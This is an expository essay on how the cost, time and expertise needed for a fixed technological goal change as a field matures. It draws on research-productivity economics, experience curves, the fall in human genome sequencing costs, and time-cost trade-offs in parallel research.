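# How the Cost, Time and Expertise Needed for a Technological Goal Change as Its Field Matures

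## What it means to ask what one fixed goal costs

The money, time and skill needed to reach a technological goal depend on when the project starts. As a field develops, researchers publish results, firms sell better instruments and components, and universities train more people. Later projects can use all of this without paying to develop it again, so the same result usually becomes cheaper, quicker and less dependent on a few experts. Sequencing a human genome, for example, now costs a tiny fraction of what it did at first, but new nuclear plants in some countries have become more expensive. Understanding these changes helps people decide whether to start a project now or wait, and forecast when a result will arrive.

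American farmers harvested roughly 100 bushels of corn per acre in 1980 and roughly 150 in 2008, according to Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the economic evidence on research productivity. If the goal is an ordinary American cornfield that yields 150 bushels per acre, someone who wanted it in 1980 still needed what turned out to be 28 years of national research. By 2008 that research was done, and the same goal required paying only for seed, fertiliser and machinery, which cost far less. The example is rough, since yields depend on farming practice and weather as well as on breeding.

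### The terms

A *fixed goal* is a technological result with a stated performance level and test of success that do not change over time. For example, "a drug that adds six months to median survival in a named cancer, in a randomised trial" is a fixed goal, but "cure cancer" is not, because it states neither a performance level nor a test. The *requirement* for a fixed goal is the least money, time and expertise that a competent project starting on a given date would need to reach it. *Field maturity* is the stock of knowledge, tools, components, suppliers and trained people that a new project can draw on.

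A requirement depends on two dates, the start and the deadline. Write C(s, T) for the lowest cost at which a competent project starting in year s could finish within T years. Moving s later while holding T fixed shows how the cost changes as the field matures, and shortening T while holding s fixed shows how much haste adds to the cost. These effects are easy to confuse because a crash programme in a young field is expensive for both reasons. For some pairs of dates, C has no value. It is hard to believe, for example, that any sum spent in 1980 would have raised the average yield to 150 bushels an acre by the next harvest. Expertise sets a similar limit, because a project can hire skilled staff only if they exist and are willing to come.

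The requirement describes the best feasible project, which is seldom the one that took place, because real projects waste money and pursue several aims at once. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Counting Intel's whole 2010 research budget as the cost of denser chips would therefore include a great deal of spending on other work.

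Luck distorts the record in the other direction, because a firm whose first compound happens to work spends much less than a competent firm could have counted on spending. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* compares drug research to a lottery in which the winners attract the attention. So "could reach" has to mean "could reach with a good chance, knowing only what people knew at the start". With hindsight almost any goal looks cheap, because much of the original cost went on finding out which route worked. The full cost of a project that succeeded without unusual luck is an upper limit on what the goal required at that date. A failed project doesn't set a lower limit, because a better one might have succeeded on the same budget.

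Research spending can also be measured in dollars or in the number of scientists it would pay for. In Clancy's example, scientists earn $20,000 a year in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, while an industry's research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million. Spending quadruples, but in each year it would pay for 1,000 scientists. A funder with a fixed budget will care about the dollars, while someone who wants to know whether the work has become easier will care more about the number of scientists.

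### When two projects have the same goal

Comparing what a goal requires at two dates makes sense only if the goal is the same at both, and a goal can change in several ways while keeping the same name.

Performance is the most obvious thing to hold fixed. In *The exponential cost of progress*, Lemire describes a hypothetical speech recogniser that takes ten years to reach a 25% error rate, ten more to reach 10% and perhaps another ten to reach 5%. The goal seems to keep receding if it is defined only as "speech recognition", but a goal fixed at a 25% error rate is met in year ten and is cheap to repeat afterwards.

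The cost of a goal can depend as much on the test for meeting it as on the performance required. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on laboratory and animal models that nearly everyone involved thinks inadequate. Cancer candidates have one of the highest clinical failure rates of any major area of medicine. "A compound that shrinks tumours in mice" is therefore a far cheaper goal than "a compound that helps patients", even when the same molecule meets both.

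The safety standard a drug must meet also affects its cost. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors treated many patients as what Scannell calls "experimental material", a practice he thinks may have been extremely productive but would cause horror today. The same molecule could cost very different amounts to develop under the rules of 1955 and the rules of today, and we could learn little from that difference about whether pharmacology had become harder.

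The cost also depends on whether the project is the first to reach the goal or is repeating it. Once an early trial shows that a biological mechanism works in people, rival firms can pursue that mechanism without paying for the laboratory model that led to it, so the second firm's cost can drop within months. This is a real gain in the field's maturity, but it comes from a single disclosure, and comparing the first firm's cost with the second's will make the field's general progress look faster than it was.

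Finally, the cost of developing a product differs from the cost of making one more of it. After a drug's patent expires, generic versions often settle at around 10% of the branded price, but the cost of discovering and testing a comparable new drug may have risen over the same years. Similarly, leading chip factories have become more expensive with each generation, while each transistor they make has become cheaper.

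In crop breeding, it can be unclear whether a goal has stayed the same. As Alston and Pardey (2022) emphasise in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, pests and plant diseases evolve, so breeders have to keep working just to stop crop yields from falling. Reaching a given wheat yield under the pests of 2010 could therefore be called a new goal, or the same goal as under the pests of 1980 but more expensive. Either is acceptable if the description of the goal makes the choice clear.

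### The moving frontier

A *moving frontier* is a target that rises with the state of the art, such as "double chip density again". Much of the literature on whether research is becoming harder is about such targets, and its findings do not hold for fixed goals.

Clancy's corn figures show how this happens. He describes American agricultural research between 1980 and 2008 as roughly constant, and yields as rising by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because the base grew, that same 1.5 bushels was a gain of 1.5% at the start and 1.0% at the end. So another 1.5 bushels cost about the same in 2008 as in 1980, another 1.5% cost more, and the fixed target of 150 bushels came steadily closer until it needed no further research. (Clancy warns that the real calculations are less simple, and other counts show crop research growing a good deal.)

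Bloom and colleagues chose the percentage version. They did so because standard models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant percentage rate, and they wanted to test that assumption. Their method is to divide one growth figure by one measure of effort:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

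The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This is how many of those workers the money could have hired, so it also counts spending on equipment and materials. If the standard assumption were right, this ratio would stay constant.

For computer chips, the growth rate is Moore's law: the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measured effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Effort rose 18-fold but growth did not speed up, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, Bloom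 and colleagues still report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The direction of the 18-fold increase seems safe, but its size is much less so. Counting research more narrowly lowers the factor to 8, and counting only Intel raises it to 347. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the main figure at 78, with alternatives from 25 to 1,382. That draft left out semiconductor research at conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, and including it gives a larger 1971 base and so a smaller multiple. For crops, the choice of which research to count can even turn a fall in research productivity into a rise. In the same draft, research productivity in cotton falls nearly fourfold if only seed research is counted, but rises slightly if crop protection research is included.

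Alston and Pardey, who are agricultural economists, have a deeper objection. Bloom and colleagues match research to growth in the same year, or in the next few years, and treat every gain as permanent. Agricultural research can take decades to reach its full effect, and the effect fades as pests adapt and newer methods replace older ones. Economists who study industrial research often describe this with a stock of usable knowledge, K:

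K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + R(t − g)

Here R is research spending, g is the delay before it has any effect, and δ is the share of the stock that goes out of use each year, commonly set at 15%. If spending stays constant, K eventually settles at R/δ, and both K and productivity stop growing. Under this model, productivity growth should therefore slow when research spending is constant, even if researchers are as good at their jobs as ever. The stock K is also the closest thing in this literature to a measure of field maturity, though it leaves out suppliers and trained people, and under the equation it can shrink.

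Alston and Pardey also object to dividing spending by wages, since laboratories buy much besides labour. This objection matters less, because when they used a price index for research instead, measured research productivity in the whole American economy still fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, against about 40-fold in the original. Their wheat data are a stronger challenge. The number of American wheat breeders has stayed near 200 full-time scientists since 1970, while the number of new varieties released each year rose from 20 to 30 in the late 1980s and 1990s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. Varieties per breeder therefore rose, but wheat yields grew only linearly. Counting varieties is also an imperfect way to measure progress, since a breeder can release many that differ little.

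Researchers still disagree about the measured decline in research productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that patents per unit of research input are rising, while firms' growth, after accounting for patenting, has weakened. Ekerdt and Wu (2025), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute part of the decline to a change in the mix of ability among researchers as a larger share of the workforce entered research, and they expect this effect to be temporary. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure research productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes studies that measure input in dollars or full-time staff, and output in patents or economy-wide productivity.

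Hardly anyone disputes the narrower finding. Clancy's review concludes that constant percentage gains have required growing effort almost everywhere economists have looked. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and Alston and Pardey say they would have disagreed much less with a paper limited to that question.

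### Why a dearer doubling goes with a cheaper transistor

The chip result is compatible with a large fall in the research effort needed to add a fixed number of transistors to a chip, as the paper's own figures show. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by roughly three million. The doubling under way in 2014 took 18 times the research effort of the one under way in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors to each chip. Research effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000.

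The change is more drastic for someone who wants only as many transistors as a 1971 processor had. That number was the frontier in 1971, but by 2014 reaching it needed no new semiconductor research, and the circuit would have filled a negligible part of a chip made that year. The 18-fold increase applies only to designers who want to go beyond the best chip of the day.

A fixed goal can also lie ahead of the frontier. Suppose the goal is the chip density of 2014, and use actual research effort, assumed to have grown smoothly, as a stand-in for the effort required. In 1971 all of that effort lay ahead. By the middle of 1992 the industry had completed half of the doublings, but about 80% of the effort remained. In 2004 a little over half remained. The remaining effort fell every year, slowly at first and quickly at the end, even though each doubling took more effort than the one before. Tracking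 only the effort per doubling would therefore show the field getting harder, but not that this goal was getting easier to reach.

### Eroom's law, and whether each new drug is the same goal

Medicine has a well-known counterpart. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell and his co-authors named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in 2012 because it occurred while the tools for drug research improved enormously. DNA sequencing, high-throughput screening and computational chemistry all became common or orders of magnitude cheaper in those decades.

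By most of the tests above, each drug approval is a different goal, so the hundredfold rise in the cost of a drug is not a strong counterexample to the idea that goals become cheaper as fields mature. Scannell writes that an approval today is not the same as one in the 1960s, though many productivity measures treat it as if it were. A new drug also has to perform better than before, because it competes with every good old one. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. In areas where research went well, such as antibiotics and antidepressants, cheap and effective drugs leave little reward for another, so firms have moved towards diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory models are poor predictors of what will work in people. The series also counts only approvals of new drugs, so it would not record an old drug being made again at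 a tenth of the price.

Drug approvals per dollar have recovered a little since 2010, but the same caution applies to this recovery, because the average approved drug has again changed somewhat. Newer drugs each have fewer eligible patients, partly because firms have turned to rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which better laboratory models exist.

A fixed-goal version of the question would take one treatment, say a blood-pressure drug as effective as the best of 1965, and compare its cost at two dates. For a patient or a health service, the cost has clearly fallen, since the drug is now an inexpensive generic. For a firm that had to develop an equivalent molecule from scratch, the change in cost is uncertain. The chemistry would be cheaper than in 1965, but the clinical trials would have to meet a stricter standard, and a count of approvals per dollar cannot separate the two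 effects. The firm must follow current rules, so it has to budget for the extra cost of the trials. But that extra cost is partly due to the stricter standard, and the hundredfold figure does not show how much more expensive any one treatment has become to develop.

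## Why the same goal usually gets cheaper to reach

Later projects usually reach the same result at lower cost for five reasons. Their teams know that the result is possible and which approaches fail, general tools have become cheaper, suppliers sell parts that earlier teams had to make, written methods and trained staff are available, and producers have learned from making earlier units. Several of these usually operate at once, but they are worth separating because some continue while a project waits and others stop if everyone waits.

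### Knowledge, tools, parts and people

Before anyone has reached a goal, a project has to budget for approaches that fail. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $10 million to try. A project that wants a 90% chance of success must budget for nine of them, or $90 million. Once someone has succeeded and published the method, the next project needs only $10 million. Published failures also help, since ruling out five approaches would leave five to try and cut the budget to $50 million.

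Sometimes the valuable discovery is which problem to work on. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, describe how the Wright brothers compared flying to riding a bicycle, where the rider has to keep correcting the balance. This led them to treat control in the air as a central problem, which many others who tried to build aircraft never identified. After the Wrights had flown, their successors could start out knowing that they had to solve it.

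General tools become cheaper because many fields pay for their development. Basnet and Magee note that craftsmen learned to grind lenses for spectacles, and that this skill made better telescopes possible. Computers are a modern example. But a cheaper tool helps a project only in proportion to what the project spends on it. If computing makes up a fifth of the budget, making it free would save only a fifth, unless the project can redesign its work to use more computing and less of something else.

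Buying parts instead of developing them reduces the money and expertise a project needs. Someone building a small drone today can buy the motors, battery, camera and motion sensors. If a sensor costs $100 million to develop and the supplier sells 100 million of them, development adds only $1 to the price of each. The drone builder also doesn't need to know how to design one.

Manuals, software, technical standards and university courses let newcomers learn in months what the pioneers worked out over years. Software is the easiest to pass on, and better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing that some AI results need. But part of any skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people pass on through practice and contact and never fully write down. A new project gets it by hiring people who have done the work before, and a field can lose it when those people leave.

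### Learning through production

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls in a regular way as the total number built grows. An *experience curve* is the observed fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows, and Wright's law is the usual formula for it:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−α)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and α determines how fast the cost falls. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives about 0.32 as a typical α. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by about a fifth. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. Doublings soon become hard to achieve, because each requires as many new units as everyone has made so far. To halve the cost, cumulative output must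 grow almost ninefold, and to cut it to a tenth, output must grow about 1,300-fold.

The same extra output therefore lowers costs more for a young technology than for an old one, as Mercure (2012) points out in *FTT:Power*, a model of the world's power sector. On an 80% curve, making another 100 units cuts the cost by a fifth if 100 have already been made, but by only about 0.3% if 10,000 have.

Learning is only one possible cause of an experience curve. Firms that produce more can also use larger factories and spread their fixed costs over more units. Lower prices can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The curve leaves out development costs.

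### Calendar time or cumulative output

Other researchers describe falling costs using only the date:

cost = b × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, b is the cost at the start, and the cost falls by the same percentage every year. This formula extends Moore's law from chips to technology in general. Taken literally, it means that costs fall whatever anyone does, while Wright's law means that they fall because people keep producing.

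*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests both formulas, and several others, on the costs and output of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with annual records covering between 10 and 39 years. It fits each formula to a technology's data up to a given year, predicts costs in later years, and measures the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the calendar formula was close behind. The size of the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula based on annual output, which represents economies of scale without any learning, did worse over short periods but not much worse overall. The paper concludes that learning and economies of scale both matter.

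Devendra Sahal had already suggested in 1979 why the two main formulas might be hard to tell apart. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, so that it is proportional to e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

cost ∝ e^(−αgt)

The cost then falls steadily over time, at the rate m = αg. For example, if output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, the cost falls by about 7% a year and both formulas fit equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every technology they studied, and that their measured values of α closely matched m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later comparison, also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one formula was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

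The formulas would give different forecasts if output suddenly grew much faster or stopped growing, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to learn which one would be right. Someone who expects output to keep growing as before can mostly ignore this uncertainty. But it is very important to a government that wants to know whether buying more solar panels will bring their price down sooner, and the government can't work that out from past prices alone.

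### Why tightly linked designs improve slowly

Some technologies improve much faster than others. Basnet and Magee put annual improvement rates at 3% to 65%. McNerney and colleagues built a model in which much of the difference comes from how strongly the parts of a design depend on each other.

In the model, a design has n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects the costs of d components: the component itself and d − 1 others. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt, for instance, may also change what it costs to pack the boxes. The design improves by trial and error:

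1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise return to the old ones.

The simplest case is d = 1, with new costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a component costs 0.5, half of all attempts will lower its cost, but if it costs 0.1, only one in ten will. Each success halves the cost on average, and the next success then takes about twice as many attempts, so the cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/(number of attempts).

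When d = 3, three costs change together and their total has to fall. Once all three costs have halved, the chance of drawing a better combination is only an eighth of what it was (½ × ½ × ½), so progress slows down much more. After many attempts, the general result is

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 when new costs are spread evenly. The formula is Wright's law with attempts in place of output, and α = 1/(γd). With γ = 1, it gives these values:

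| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost after each doubling of attempts | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of before | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 5 | 87% | 32 times |

So d = 3 comes close to the typical 80% curve. The number of components, n, doesn't affect the long-run rate, but a design with more components takes longer to reach it.

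Real designs have some components with many links and others with few. In the model, the component that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how quickly the whole design's cost falls. If there is only one such component, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, but if several are equally hard to improve, their improvements average out and the cost falls more smoothly.

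McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing engineers' charts of the links in different technologies with how fast those technologies had improved, but they did not carry out this test, and γ is difficult to measure separately. The model also assumes that attempts are random and that the links never change, whereas engineers learn from earlier attempts and often redesign products to have fewer links. Even so, the basic idea agrees with engineering experience. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's work on why designers can separate the functions of a computer chip more cleanly than those of a machine that carries power. In such a machine, the parts that send and receive power have to match, and many parts do several jobs to keep the machine small, so one change forces others.

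### Whether a project can afford to wait

In this model, costs fall only when someone makes an attempt, but the people making attempts may have some other purpose. *Directed effort* is work done to reach the goal in question, such as a company building successive prototypes of its own product. *Spillover* is progress towards the goal that comes from work done for other purposes, such as the better lenses that became available to astronomers.

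Someone who waits will still benefit from spillover from other fields, but directed work on the goal continues only if somebody else pays for it. Suppose a goal costs $100 million today and the cost has been falling by 20% a year. Work in other fields alone would cut it by 5% a year, and groups pursuing the goal account for the rest. The goal would cost about $33 million in five years if the trend continued, but about $77 million if all of those groups stopped work to wait for the lower price.

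A single laboratory in a busy field can therefore wait fairly safely for costs to fall, because its absence barely changes the pace. If the field's main funder waits, costs will fall more slowly, because its spending causes much of the fall. Early funding also matters in Mercure's model of the power sector, where new energy technologies need subsidies or public research money until they can compete on price. After that, sales and learning reinforce each other. Experience with one technology can also carry over to related ones in the model, so some spillover comes from within the same industry.

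### The first human genome

Sequencing the human genome is a good test of these ideas because one institute recorded the cost for two decades. Sequencing means finding the order of the chemical units, or bases, in DNA. A laboratory breaks the DNA into pieces, reads each piece, and uses computers to work out how the pieces fit together. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases.

The Human Genome Project, an international and mostly public effort, produced the first reference sequence. Early estimates of its cost rose steeply as scientists studied the work more closely. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* reports that participants in a 1985 workshop expected to spend about $100 million over ten to twenty years. By 1988, the US National Academy of Sciences had outlined a project costing $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total.

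The project finished in 2003 after about 13 years, and the US share cost about $2.7 billion, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US agency that led much of the work. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) attributes the early finish partly to a deliberate focus on developing technology. The $2.7 billion also paid for that technology, for work on other species and for research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion worldwide, including about $300 million for a draft, which took 15 months, and $150 million to finish it. Much of the rest paid for mapping the genome so that researchers knew where the pieces belonged.

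NHGRI also estimated that producing a second reference sequence with the methods available by 2003 would have cost about $50 million, a tenth to a twentieth of the cost of the first. Most of the mechanisms described above could have contributed to the saving. By then the centres had proven methods, experienced staff and automated machines that had replaced much slower equipment. NHGRI does not estimate how much of the saving came from each cause.

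Celera, a private company led by the biologist Craig Venter, shows how much a late start can help. It began in 1998, about eight years after the public project, and both published drafts at the same time in 2001. Celera could buy the new automated machines from the beginning. Because it also combined its own data with sequences the public project had released, its spending would understate what an independent project needed at that date.

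Later projects mostly had a different goal, which was to sequence a particular person's genome. Once a reference exists, a laboratory can *resequence* another person's genome by matching each piece to its place in the reference and listing the differences. The result is usually a draft, less accurate than the finished reference, which had fewer than one error in 100,000 bases. A person's two sets of chromosomes contain about 6 billion bases. Craig Venter and James Watson were among the first people to have their genomes published, in 2007 and 2008.

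### How the cost of sequencing fell

NHGRI's main series starts in 2001 and ends in 2022. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, give the full figures, along with an account of what drove them. Four periods stand out:

| Period | Estimated cost per genome | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | Learning and larger scale, with the same basic method |
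| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | New kinds of sequencing machine, with an existing reference |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | A new high-capacity machine |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | Smaller gains, with no single large change |

In the first period, the centres still used the chemistry of the Human Genome Project. Better sample preparation, more efficient use of chemicals and larger scale together cut the cost about thirteenfold. This part of the record looks most like learning through production. Much of the saving was also spillover from neighbouring goals, since the centres were mostly sequencing other species, including the chicken, the chimpanzee and the honeybee. Human DNA did not make up most of their output until 2009.

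Ordinary learning cannot explain the second period. On an 80% experience curve, cumulative output would have to grow more than a billionfold for costs to fall more than 900-fold. NHGRI's annual budget for sequencing centres fell slightly, from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, so their output could not have grown nearly that much. Costs fell because the centres switched to machines that read enormous numbers of short pieces at once. Output then grew because sequencing was cheaper, which reverses the causation in Wright's law.

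The goal also changed slightly when the machines did. NHGRI says its figures from January 2008 onwards assume that a reference genome already exists. Because the new machines read shorter pieces, they also had to read each base about 30 times on average, up from 6. The cost of raw sequence fell 26-fold between October 2007 and April 2008, but the estimated cost of a genome fell only about fivefold, so judging by the raw figure would have greatly overstated the progress towards a usable genome.

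The new machines came largely from directed effort. Instrument companies competed to build them, and NHGRI had been funding new methods since 2004, according to its *Extramural Research News Features* (2016). In 2008 it gave a Princeton group $920,000 to develop a way of reading single DNA molecules electrically. But the machines also depended on cameras, lasers and fast computers, which other industries had developed for their own purposes. The published cost data do not separate the effects of these two sources.

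None of that research spending appears in the cost per genome. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, equipment and overheads, but leaves out technology development and later data analysis. Adding up the cost of every genome sequenced would therefore greatly understate what the field spent to make sequencing cheap.

The high-capacity machine in the third period was Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which centres could buy, and its arrival cut the cost by two thirds in a single quarter. NHGRI's estimate then stayed a little above $1,000 for several years and first fell below it in February 2019. According to *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome*, an encyclopaedia article, the organisers of a $10 million prize for a thousand-dollar genome had cancelled it in August 2013 because they thought innovation had overtaken it. The industry was moving quickly towards a cheap genome without the prize,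 but it had not yet reached the prize's goal. NHGRI's estimate was still about $5,500, and the prize allowed no more than one error per million bases, a much stricter standard than an ordinary draft meets.

Researchers who needed many genomes early on sometimes changed the goal instead of waiting. The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, aimed to find common genetic differences in samples from over 250 people. Sequencing all of their genomes might have cost more than $2.5 billion, so the project sequenced selected parts and then tested a larger group for the differences it had found. By late 2011, going by NHGRI's figures, 250 full genomes would have cost about $2 million. Waiting until then would have been far cheaper than sequencing them all at the start, but other researchers would have gone nearly a decade without the results, which HapMap published in 2005.

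### What a genome costs now

More recent figures come from companies. In 2022 Ultima Genomics, an American maker of sequencing machines, announced that it could sequence a genome for $100, when the usual cost was about $600. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) explains that Ultima replaced an expensive glass component with a silicon wafer and used machine learning to turn images into DNA sequence. Silicon wafers and machine learning both came from outside genomics, so this drop owed more to spillover than the earlier ones did. Illumina, the leading manufacturer, soon announced a machine that it said could sequence a genome for $200.

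By October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) was advertising a $60 genome, with each base read 30 times on average. That is the company's own figure, and it depends on high volume. The company's larger machine costs $1.25 million and can sequence about 60,000 genomes a year. If a laboratory spreads the purchase price over three years, as NHGRI does with equipment, the machine adds about $7 to the cost of each genome at full capacity, but more than $400 at 1,000 genomes a year.

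Someone who wants a single genome sequenced will therefore pay closer to what a testing service charges. Human Longevity (2026), a health company, offers clinical-grade sequencing for $599. Illumina (2026) lists a more detailed kind of genome at $395, including chemicals and computer analysis. These offers differ in quality and in what they include, so the gap between them and $60 does not measure progress. NHGRI also warns that a price can be above or below the actual cost, so competition can lower prices even when the technology has not changed.

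The time and expertise needed have fallen along with the cost. The first genome projects employed thousands of specialists, and sequencing the draft alone took 15 months. Illumina says that its product needs about ten minutes of hands-on work and can process 16 genomes a day. But a hospital still needs specialists to explain what a patient's sequence means. As of 2023, clinical interpretation and counselling often cost several thousand dollars, so the cost of a useful diagnosis had fallen much less than the cost of the sequence.

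## How the deadline and the starting date change the price

The fall in sequencing costs shows how much later starters save, but the cost of a goal also depends on how soon someone wants to reach it. The *time-cost trade-off* is the extra money needed to reach the same goal sooner from the same starting date. Part of that money pays for work that would have proved unnecessary in a slower project.

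### Trying several approaches at once

Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) analyses projects in which a team can list many possible approaches but cannot tell which will work. By one account, Edison tested 1,600 materials before he found a suitable filament for his light bulb, and it later turned out that others would have worked too.

In the basic model, every approach costs c, takes one period and succeeds with probability p. The failure of one approach doesn't change the chances of the others, and one success is enough to reach the goal. A team that starts several approaches together pays for all of them, because it learns the results only at the end of the period.

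Suppose that p is 0.2 and the team never runs out of approaches. If it tries one at a time, it needs five periods on average and spends 5c. If it tries k at once, the chance that at least one works in a given period is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so

average time = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^k) periods

average cost = k × c / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

| Approaches at once (k) | Average time in periods | Average cost | Extra cost per period saved, compared with the row above |
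|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0c | – |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6c | 0.25c |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.4c | 1.5c |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11.2c | 10c |
| 20 | 1.01 | 20.2c | 83c |

Trying two approaches at once instead of one cuts the average time by 44% and raises the cost by only 11%. Going from ten to twenty costs another 9c and saves only about a tenth of a period, because ten approaches at once produce two successes on average and one is enough.

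Scherer's own calculations use a limited list of approaches. With ten approaches and the same p, the project has an 89% chance of success whatever the schedule. Running all ten together costs 10c and takes one period. Running them one at a time costs about 4.5c on average, because the team can stop after a success, but this can take up to ten periods.

Haste also adds more to the cost when the team wants to be surer of succeeding. Scherer compared doing all the work in one period with spreading it over 25. The one-period project cost about 1.4 times as much as the 25-period one if the team wanted a 50% chance of success, 3 times for a 95% chance, and 4.3 times for 99%.

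A team with a few periods to spare can save a little more by trying few approaches at first and leaving most for later, since an early success could make the rest unnecessary. With 60 approaches, six periods and a 5% chance of success for each approach, the cheapest schedule is to try 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 approaches. This costs only 3.3% less than trying ten in every period, so the exact schedule matters much less than the total time allowed.

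Making the model more realistic mostly doesn't change the shape of the curve. If some approaches are more promising than others, a patient team benefits from trying those first. If each attempt helps the team choose or improve the next one, the patient team benefits further, while a team that runs all its attempts at once learns too late to use the results.

Scherer allowed some exceptions. Teams that work side by side may exchange useful ideas, share equipment that would be too expensive for one team alone, or work harder because they are competing. A very slow project might therefore become cheaper by speeding up a little. Scherer had little evidence on how strong these effects are, but he doubted they would outweigh the savings from stopping early. A slow project can hire consultants and outside laboratories when it needs them, and he thought parallel teams inside one organisation tend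 to follow whatever ideas its leaders favour. Running many approaches also lets a team choose the best of several successes, but this helps only people who want more than the fixed goal requires.

The assumption that approaches fail independently is harder to defend. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on why forecasters are often too pessimistic, points out that a goal with several possible approaches fails only if every approach fails. That is true, but the approaches may share a weak point. If all ten rely on a material that has a 50% chance of working, running all ten gives a 45% chance of success instead of 89%, and adding more approaches that need the same material can never raise it above 50%.

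How much to spend on speed depends on how much finishing early is worth. In the example with unlimited approaches, trying four at once is best if each period saved is worth 2c, and trying nine is best if it is worth 20c. An urgent programme can therefore reasonably pay for work that its managers expect to discard. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several routes to an atomic bomb in parallel.

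### Steps that money cannot shorten

In Scherer's model, a team can finish any project in one period if it pays for enough approaches. Real projects also have steps that must happen in order. Suppose the successful approach needs three more periods of construction and testing. The project then takes eight periods on average if the team tries one approach at a time and 4.1 if it tries ten at once, but it takes at least four whatever the budget. For any shorter deadline, the cost C(s, T) is undefined.

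Novick and Pardee (1969), in *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*, observed that an office building uses standard steel, concrete and fittings that many suppliers are ready to sell, yet it takes two or three years or more to collect bids, choose contractors and build it. Military equipment is harder to speed up because manufacturers often have to build new machines before they can make the parts, and their suppliers may have to do the same. A government can immediately give the final assembler more money, but the whole chain of suppliers takes time to expand.

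Larger projects can also take longer to complete. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it. By simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2030, but the longer build times would move that to about 2035.

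Research has similar limits. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A manufacturer can always double its output by doubling all its inputs and repeating the same process. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine their results.

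Trammell gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. It can't do this in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests in parallel. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that the tools available at a given date limit how much research effort a project can use at once. Better tools raise this limit later, so as a field matures, the fastest possible project can become shorter as well as cheaper.

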